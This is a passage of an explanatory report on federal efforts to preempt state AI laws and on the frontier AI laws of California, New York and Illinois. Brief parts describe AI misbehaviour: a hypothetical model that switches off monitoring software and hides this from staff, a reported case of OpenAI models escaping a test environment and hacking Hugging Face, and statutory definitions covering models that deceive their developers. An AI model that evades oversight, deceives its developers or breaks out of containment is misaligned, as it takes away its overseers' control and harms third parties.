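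In February, after about seven months, the council replaced the pause with an ordinance that allowed most of the research under rules that went further than the federal ones. Everyone doing this research in Cambridge had to follow the NIH guidelines, whether or not they had federal money. Laboratories also had to train their staff, monitor their safety measures and include a community representative on their safety committees. P4 experiments remained illegal.

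Berkeley, Princeton and several other towns adopted their own rules, as did Maryland and New York. Most made the NIH guidelines binding rather than stopping research. As the theory predicts, the prospect of more local rules led many scientists to support a federal law that would override local ones. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, but disagreed about whether cities and states could set stricter rules and how closely the government should supervise laboratories.

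None of the bills passed. New experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories were unlikely to cause an epidemic, and university researchers lobbied against the stricter proposals. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the main Senate bill, withdrew his support for it that fall. The NIH soon began to relax its guidelines. Scientists also had less reason to want a federal limit on how strict local rules could be once Cambridge had shown that such rules could allow most research.

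The biotechnology industry grew in Cambridge despite the ordinance. The city extended its rules to commercial work in 1981, the company Biogen opened there soon afterward, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centers for the industry. Harvard and MIT were probably the main attraction, but clear local rules may have helped by making another sudden pause less likely.

### What replaced the state rules

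| Case | What states or cities lost | Did a federal rule replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1967 | The power to set standards for new cars, except in California | Yes, with national standards; other states could copy California's from 1977 |
| California's vehicle waivers, 2025 | Stricter rules for cars and trucks, in California and the states that copied it | No; the states are challenging the cancellation in court |
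| Spam, 2003 | Consent requirements and most other email rules, apart from those on deception | Partly; people can opt out, but individuals can't sue |
| Food labels, 2016 | Vermont's required wording and similar laws elsewhere | Yes, but with a weaker rule that became mandatory more than five years later |
| Internet access taxes, 1998 | New taxes at first, and eventually all of them | No |
| DNA research, 1977 | Nothing, because the federal bills failed | None was needed; local rules continued alongside the NIH guidelines |

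These six cases can't show how often Congress overrides state laws or how often it provides a replacement. They are well-known disputes chosen to illustrate different outcomes, and Congress acted in five of them. A fair sample would include many state laws that Congress ignored, as well as cases like data breach notices, where Congress left the state laws in place.

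## Federal pressure without a new statute: executive orders, agencies and courts

Congress has not passed a statute overriding state AI laws, as it did for state laws on spam and food labels, so President Trump has tried to restrain the states with existing executive powers. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, to look for grants they can withhold from states that have such laws, and to explain when existing federal law overrides them.

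### What an executive order can do

The order did not cancel any state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) explains that such an order can't preempt state law by itself, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized. Companies have to keep obeying a state AI law until a court blocks it.

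Ropes & Gray describes several ways to get a preemption claim into court. A company can raise preemption as a defense when a state tries to fine it, or sue the responsible state official first if there is a credible threat of enforcement. A state can sue another state whose law injures it. The Justice Department can file in support of any of these challengers or sue a state directly, as it has done over immigration laws in Texas and Iowa and a gun law in Missouri.

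Anyone who challenges a state AI law in court must show that it violates a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or the Constitution. By the order's own account, no national AI standard exists yet. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. States can cite that vote as a sign that Congress did not want to displace their laws, although courts are often reluctant to draw conclusions from failed bills.

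### The order's six instructions

| Instruction | Legal power behind it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | The federal government's right to sue states and join other suits | Set up in January 2026; the department has since filed in cases against Colorado and Minnesota |
| The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state AI laws | None over the states; the list guides other agencies | Due March 11, 2026; apparently still unpublished |
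| Commerce must deny some broadband money to states on the list | Control over grants, within the terms Congress set | Guidance due March 11; still incomplete in late September |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | The Communications Act | The deadline depends on the Commerce list |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Proposed statement published July 1, 2026 |
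| White House advisers must draft a law for Congress | The president's right to recommend legislation | Framework released in March 2026 |

The attorney general created the task force in a January 9 memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. It is unclear how much of the department's AI work goes through the task force. Jenner & Block noted that when the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, its announcement did not mention the task force.

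The order tells the Commerce Department to include in its list, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The disclosure language could cover the state laws on frontier models, which require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Until Commerce publishes the list, the FCC's 90-day deadline doesn't begin, and no state can lose broadband money for being on it.

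The order bars the advisers from proposing a draft law that would preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, state governments' purchase and use of AI tools, or data centers, apart from general permitting reforms. These exceptions don't bind the task force. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Yet in August the Justice Department filed in a case against a Minnesota law that the state defends partly as a measure against child sexual abuse material.

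### Broadband grants

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet service. About $21 billion will be left after states pay for the networks they have planned. The order makes states with listed AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment" funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also tells every agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting law could get such a grant by promising not to enforce it during the grant period.

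The qualification about federal law matters because Congress, not the president, controls spending. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld the threat to withhold highway money from states over their drinking age, but it said that grant conditions must be clear and related to the program's purpose. Congress had written the drinking-age condition into a statute, whereas it created BEAD in 2021 without mentioning state AI laws. Several federal appeals courts stopped the first Trump administration from adding immigration conditions to police grants because Congress had not authorized them, though one court disagreed. The order requires Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the networks that BEAD pays for, in an attempt to connect the condition to broadband.

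Commerce has repeatedly put off the decision. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance a few days before the March deadline (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*). Its head told Congress in June to expect the guidance "this summer" (Roll Call 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). In September the agency assigned some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service, but said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of that month, six senators from both parties were still asking for guidance (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

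The delay keeps money from states whether or not they regulate AI, which may explain why Republicans such as Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy signed the senators' letter. It also makes the condition harder to challenge, because judges usually don't review an agency's decision until it is final.

### The FTC's deception theory

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that applies this ban to AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

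1. AI companies tell users, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's goals.
2. A company that deliberately steers its system toward some other goal without telling users may therefore deceive them. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count.
3. A state law may push a company to do this. The FTC's main example is Colorado, where a developer might change a model's output to avoid liability for discrimination by its customers.
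4. Obeying a state law is no defense to a charge of deception under federal law.
5. To the extent that a state law requires deception, it conflicts with the FTC Act, which overrides it.

Suppose an employer asks an AI system to rank job applicants by how much they are likely to sell. The developer, fearing liability under state law, has adjusted the rankings to reduce differences between racial groups. Under the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived the employer, who expected the system's best prediction and got something else.

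The developer could obey both laws by telling the employer about the adjustment, because the employer would then know what it was getting. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) makes this its central objection to the preemption claim. Moriarty, who advised a former Democratic chair of the FTC, concludes that the agency can rely only on "obstacle" preemption, the claim that a state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

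Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could respond that state laws push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. The agency wants disclosures to be prominent and lasting, and it would not accept one "buried in terms of service". This argument might work against a law that requires many small, hidden adjustments. But it depends on users expecting an AI system to ignore discrimination law, which a court might doubt.

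Other critics deny that the FTC can preempt state laws this way. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that only Congress can make this decision and that the statement would discourage companies from obeying valid state laws. The think tank TechFreedom wrote to the agency in March, before the proposal came out. Its *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) points out that Section 5 doesn't expressly preempt any state law, and that courts have long let states enforce their own bans on deception alongside it. TechFreedom also found only 13 consumer protection cases about AI on the FTC's website. None seemed to have produced a ruling on the merits, so the agency had little settled law to summarize.

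The statement was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 31, 2026. In a final version, the FTC would tell companies how it reads the law, but judges would not have to agree. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

The theory hardly applies to the frontier AI laws. A developer can publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, or report a dangerous incident to a state, without changing its model's truthful answers. The plan might lead the model to refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon, but an open refusal doesn't mislead the user.

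### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

In May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban AI tools that turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a realistic nude image. Legislators approved the ban 197 to 1 across both chambers. The law requires companies that run websites, apps and other software to stop users from creating such images. The state can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. According to xAI, a company can be liable even if it did not know about an image or intend anyone to make it.

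xAI, whose Grok tool can edit photos, sued in late July, days before the law took effect. It argued that the law restricts free speech, and said that it already bans such images and tries to block them. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. The department argued that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no side on whether to block the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A 2025 federal law makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. Minnesota's law also applies to the tools that make them.

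On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his view that a company truly afraid of serious harm would have sued sooner. Frank called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

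On October 2 the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Courts normally consider who is likely to win before issuing such an order, so it is a good sign for xAI. But it doesn't show whether the judges accepted the free speech argument, and nothing suggests that the Justice Department's filing decided the matter.

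### Free speech limits on state AI laws

The First Amendment limits state laws even when Congress has done nothing, so it may be a greater threat to state AI laws than preemption. A court first has to decide whether a law restricts speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The law firm Manatt expects the Justice Department to argue that AI outputs are speech and that state rules for them restrict speech based on its content (*The Coming AI Preemption War*). If courts agree, a state will usually have to show that it has a compelling reason for its rule and that the rule is narrow.

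AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most frontier AI rules don't dictate a model's output, so the free speech question is whether a state can require these disclosures from developers. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to give factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, but stricter when the state requires it to express an opinion.

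The closest precedent against the states is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and similar content. A federal appeals court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made the companies take positions on disputed political issues. An AI developer could similarly argue that having to publish a plan for catastrophic risk makes it take a position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. California could reply that its AI law requires the company to describe how it tests and secures its own product, and lets it choose the methods. The state seems to have the better argument, especially for incident reports, which are mostly factual.

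Manatt names California's frontier law as a possible target for the task force. But the Justice Department has filed in the Colorado and Minnesota cases, which concern discrimination and sexual images. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a different disclosure law, arguing that it compels speech. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### Net neutrality and the limits of agencies

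Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC adopted such rules in 2015, when it classified broadband as a service it could regulate closely. In 2017, under new leadership, it voted to reclassify broadband as a service it had much less power over. It repealed most of the rules and barred states from adopting their own.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but struck down its blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had given up the authority it would have needed to impose such rules, and an agency that can't regulate a subject generally can't stop states from regulating it. The court left open whether a particular state rule might conflict with federal law.

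California had passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and internet providers sued, arguing that it conflicted with the federal policy of light regulation. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), another appeals court refused to block the law. An agency with power over a subject can sometimes override state law by deciding that the subject is best left unregulated, but the FCC had largely given up its power over broadband.

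If the FCC adopted a national reporting standard for AI developers and declared that it replaced California's, the agency would first have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models. Ropes & Gray notes that the FCC can preempt state rules that prevent companies from providing "telecommunications service", but the order doesn't explain how that would cover AI. The FCC might have a case against a state rule on AI that phone companies use to run their networks, but it would have a much weaker one against a rule about testing whether a model can design weapons.

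These cases protect states only while agencies lack authority. If Congress gave an agency power over frontier models, the agency's deliberate choice of a lenient rule could block a stricter state rule, as federal regulators' choice on airbags did in *Geier*.

California's victory in court has not ended federal pressure on its net neutrality law. In November 2026 the state accepted federal broadband money but disputed conditions that could affect the law (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse the $1.4 billion because they feared it would lose its own rules, and NTIA did not change its position (Neenan 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

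### California's pause on nuclear plants

*PG&E v. Energy Commission* (1983) is the main precedent for a state that wants to pause a technology the federal government is promoting. The Supreme Court upheld California's pause on new nuclear plants, imposed over concerns about waste disposal. Two utilities had argued that the pause intruded on federal control of nuclear safety and frustrated Congress's goal of developing nuclear power.

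The Supreme Court agreed that states could not regulate radiation safety at nuclear plants, but it found that Congress had let them decide whether they needed more power and what it should cost. California argued that plants might have to shut down if they had nowhere to send their waste, leaving customers with high costs and too little electricity. The Court accepted this reason and declined to look for a hidden motive. It also held that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power "at all costs".

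Congress had passed statutes to promote nuclear power, but they did not defeat California's nuclear pause. That precedent helps states answer the argument that their AI laws obstruct a national policy of AI dominance, because the policy the task force enforces comes from an executive order rather than a statute.

The case would help states less if Congress gave a federal agency sole control over AI safety. California's frontier law is openly about preventing catastrophes, so the state could not easily defend it as an economic measure. A pause on data centers would be easier to defend, because a state could say, as California did in 1983, that it was protecting the power supply and keeping bills down. For now, no federal agency has such control, so states can regulate AI safety openly.

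### Pork and effects across state lines

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and the order claims that some state AI laws violate it by regulating beyond the state's borders.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that claim hard to defend. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and meat from one pig may go to many places, so farmers elsewhere said they would have to change how they raised their animals. The Supreme Court upheld the law, which treated farmers inside and outside the state the same, and rejected the idea that a state law is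 almost automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states.

A state frontier AI law has a similar defense. California's law applies to developers inside and outside the state, and several of the largest are based in California, so it would be hard to argue that the law protects the state's own companies. A developer that trains one model for the whole country is in much the same position as a farmer who can't raise pigs separately for the California market.

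But the decision left open two grounds for challenging state laws. A majority of the justices still thought that courts could strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits, and four of them would have sent the pork case back to examine this question further. The Court also did not rule out challenges to laws that directly regulate business with no connection to the state. California's pork law applied only to meat sold there, but a safety plan may govern how a company trains and guards a model in another state, even before anyone in California can use it. A challenge on this second ground would be much stronger if the company never offered the model in California and had no office there.

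Companies can sometimes limit the changes a state's rule requires to users in that state. xAI told the Minnesota court that it would suspend features for users there because it feared fines. This weakens the claim that the law forces changes on the whole country. A rule about training is harder to confine to one state, since the same model serves everyone.

### Why weak legal claims can still work

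A claim that loses in court can still delay a law for years. The Justice Department sued California over its net neutrality law within hours of the governor signing it in 2018. The state agreed not to enforce the law while the Mozilla case was pending, and didn't start until March 2021. By then the president had changed and the department had dropped its suit. Minnesota enforced its ban for about two months before the appeals court suspended it.

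Threats to funding can also influence states before anyone challenges them in court. If the government divided BEAD's remaining $21 billion equally among 56 states and territories, each would get $375 million. A governor who saw a 10% chance of losing that money permanently would face an expected loss of $37.5 million, plus the cost of a lawsuit and a long wait for the funds. That may be enough to stop a bill with modest support, even if the state's lawyers expect to win.

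The order has not stopped states from legislating. EPIC cites about 1,400 AI bills in the first half of 2026, compared with about 1,200 in all of 2025. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reports interest from both parties. Mary Edly-Allen, who told the Associated Press "we're pretty independent", sponsored the frontier AI bill that Illinois legislators passed almost unanimously six months after the order.

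These numbers don't show what the bills would have contained without the order. ABC News reports that legislators had turned from broad laws to narrower ones, but that shift began before the order. Federal pressure probably matters most where a law already has powerful opponents in its own state, because they can cite the risk of a lawsuit or lost grants as a reason to weaken the law. Illinois's bill had few such opponents in the legislature.

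## State frontier AI laws: how one template passed in three states

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on frontier AI models, with much of the same text. The laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, but they don't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. California's legislature had earlier passed a much stronger bill, which the governor vetoed.

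### The bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they controlled and to give their safety plans to the attorney general. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to a LegiPlex summary, developers would also have needed an independent audit every year from 2026.

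OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After a round of amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual for a state bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialized model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security", while a large model would face strict rules even for trivial tasks. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence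 of what AI systems can do.

Newsom's objection about size explains little of what happened next, because the law he signed a year later also selects models by computing power. That law limits most duties to companies with high revenue, and it drops the liability, the shutdown requirement and the audits. His veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and concern for that industry probably mattered at least as much as the threshold.

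### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, published in June 2025, proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the resulting law, describes the reasoning: rules written too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may expose people to serious risks. The state should therefore let companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but make them disclose the evidence and give officials ways to check it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group and co-wrote the Carnegie report, so this is a sympathetic account.

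In July 2025 Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, according to the California Legislature: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended one of his social media messages announcing the new version with the words "No liability". Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before the final vote. A California State Assembly analysis called the approach "very light-touch".

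Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. He called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

*SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics. The developer must explain, for example, how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. It must follow the framework, but no official has to approve it. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

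### New York rewrites its own law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The New York bill was tougher than SB 53. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

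The technology industry pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to change the bill, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. She signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. In an accompanying memo, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

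The amendments repealed the core of the original act and replaced it with text that mostly follows California's. They removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. Maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

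The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) copies from California's SB 53. SB 53 begins with a finding that California is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". The New York bill makes the same finding about New York and keeps a reference to forecasting wildfires. Kim found that state AI bills rarely reuse text from other states, so the frontier laws are an exception.

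New York did keep a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including new reporting requirements, so the state can make its law stricter, at least on disclosure, without another legislative vote.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the law as modeled on California's and New York's.

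The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines parts of several bills. Its definitions and whistleblower section are close to those in California's law, while its 72-hour deadline, registration requirement and fees resemble New York's. The Illinois law's audit section revives an idea from SB 1047, a California bill that failed, including the rule that a company must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is available plus five years. Washington State's failed privacy bill similarly became the basis for Virginia's privacy law.

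From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the public gets a redacted report and a summary. The audit tests whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on its framework and disclosures, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

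| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
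| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Protect employees who work on the risk of critical incidents; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | None in the act | Similar to California's |
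| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Whistleblowers in California can bring their own suits over retaliation.

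### One incident in three states

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue sells a frontier model nationwide. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, its staff find that the model has been switching off monitoring software during ordinary work and hiding this from them. Nobody is hurt, but the company concludes that the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The behavior is therefore a critical safety incident under all three laws.

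| Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|
| 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9 | The frontier AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9 | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Tuesday, March 21 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Each state requires the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and a short description. The reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company could write one report on Wednesday and send it to all four offices. If it found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

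The deadlines may start at different times. California's starts when an incident is discovered, while Illinois's starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the company reasonably believed on Monday that an incident had occurred but confirmed it only on Friday, the Illinois deadline would pass before then. New York's law might not apply if the company used the model only inside its San Francisco office.

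A company that ignored all three deadlines would risk up to $3 million in penalties for a first offense. For the smallest company covered, which takes in just over $500 million a year, that is about two days' revenue.

The three laws differ but don't conflict, so a developer that meets the shortest deadline and the strictest disclosure rule complies with all three. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises that compliance programs built for California and New York should need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois before the audits begin. Complying with three laws instead of one has so far mostly added separate forms, registrations and fees.

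The thresholds the states now share may diverge, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions by January 2027. New York's office may also add its own reporting rules. If ten states each required an audit to a different standard, companies could argue much more convincingly that they face a patchwork of rules.

All three laws also let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of some of its own requirements. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard more broadly, but only if that standard included independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

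### Why this template passed

Colorado's broad AI act applied to landlords, lenders, hospitals and employers across the state, many of whom could object to their legislators. The frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen companies, most of them based in California, so an Illinois legislator who voted for SB 315 upset very few local businesses.

The laws also require things that the leading developers were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. SB 53 contains a finding that major developers had voluntarily made this "an industry best practice", though not all disclosed enough. The reports companies release with new models, often called system cards, can satisfy the law's requirement for a report on each model. A developer that already does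 this work gives up little and can be sure that its competitors must do it too.

European rules made the state laws even easier to comply with, because a company already preparing documents for the EU can prepare similar ones for California and New York with fairly little extra work. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for showing compliance with its AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most powerful models for a risk framework, a report on each model and notice of serious incidents, with deadlines from two to fifteen days. The act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

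These conditions divided the industry. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom that August to treat companies that followed the European code as complying with California's requirements, but the final law does not do so. Both companies spoke favorably of New York's law when Hochul signed it, while still calling for a federal one. But Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, when he ran for Congress.

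Governors seem to have shaped the template more than legislatures did. The California and New York legislatures both passed stronger bills, but each governor, wary of driving away the industry, insisted on something close to a disclosure law. Illinois has fewer frontier developers to lose, which may have made it easier for Governor Pritzker to accept audits.

States made much more progress on frontier AI than on AI in hiring or lending. The small number of covered companies and the low cost of compliance explain this difference better than Congress's failure to act does. That failure is a common explanation, and all three governors mentioned it in some form, but Congress had not passed a law in either area.

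### Objections from both sides

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed SB 53. They objected that it focused on large developers and left out smaller ones whose models might be just as dangerous. Newsom had made the same argument against SB 1047. Opponents also argued that the risks are national, so Congress should set the rules. Andreessen Horowitz warned that state laws could hurt startups and entrench the largest companies.

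The last objection is hard to reconcile with the first, since extending the law to small developers would add to the burden on startups, which the revenue threshold is meant to spare. SB 53 itself states that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require more legislation. The argument for a national rule is stronger, but it leaves open what states should do while there is no federal rule.

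Other critics think the laws demand too little. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says industry lobbying led to the removal of safety and liability provisions from the California bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments excluded most workers from the law's special whistleblower protections. These apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations.

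Relying on companies' own frameworks also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can face a penalty for breaking a specific promise but can hardly break a vague one. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Public criticism and the laws' ban on misleading statements limit how much a company can weaken its commitments, but neither sets a minimum level of safety.

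### Enforcement so far

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Jenner & Block expected Attorney General Rob Bonta's office to enforce it, but Bonta does not appear to have brought a public case under the law by early December.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, saying that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. A company's compliance can therefore depend on how it wrote its framework.

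SB 53 had a more serious test that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody can fall outside all four kinds of critical safety incident the law defines. Two require a death or bodily injury. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The last requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

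New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word, so their laws would probably not have covered the hack either. New York's office may be able to require more through its rules, while California and Illinois would probably need to amend their statutes to do the same.

Wiener said after the hack that Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, Constantin reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November, Ziosi still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to work on. By January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which will give the public its first official count, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business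 and Professions Code*.

### Other states and the next round of bills

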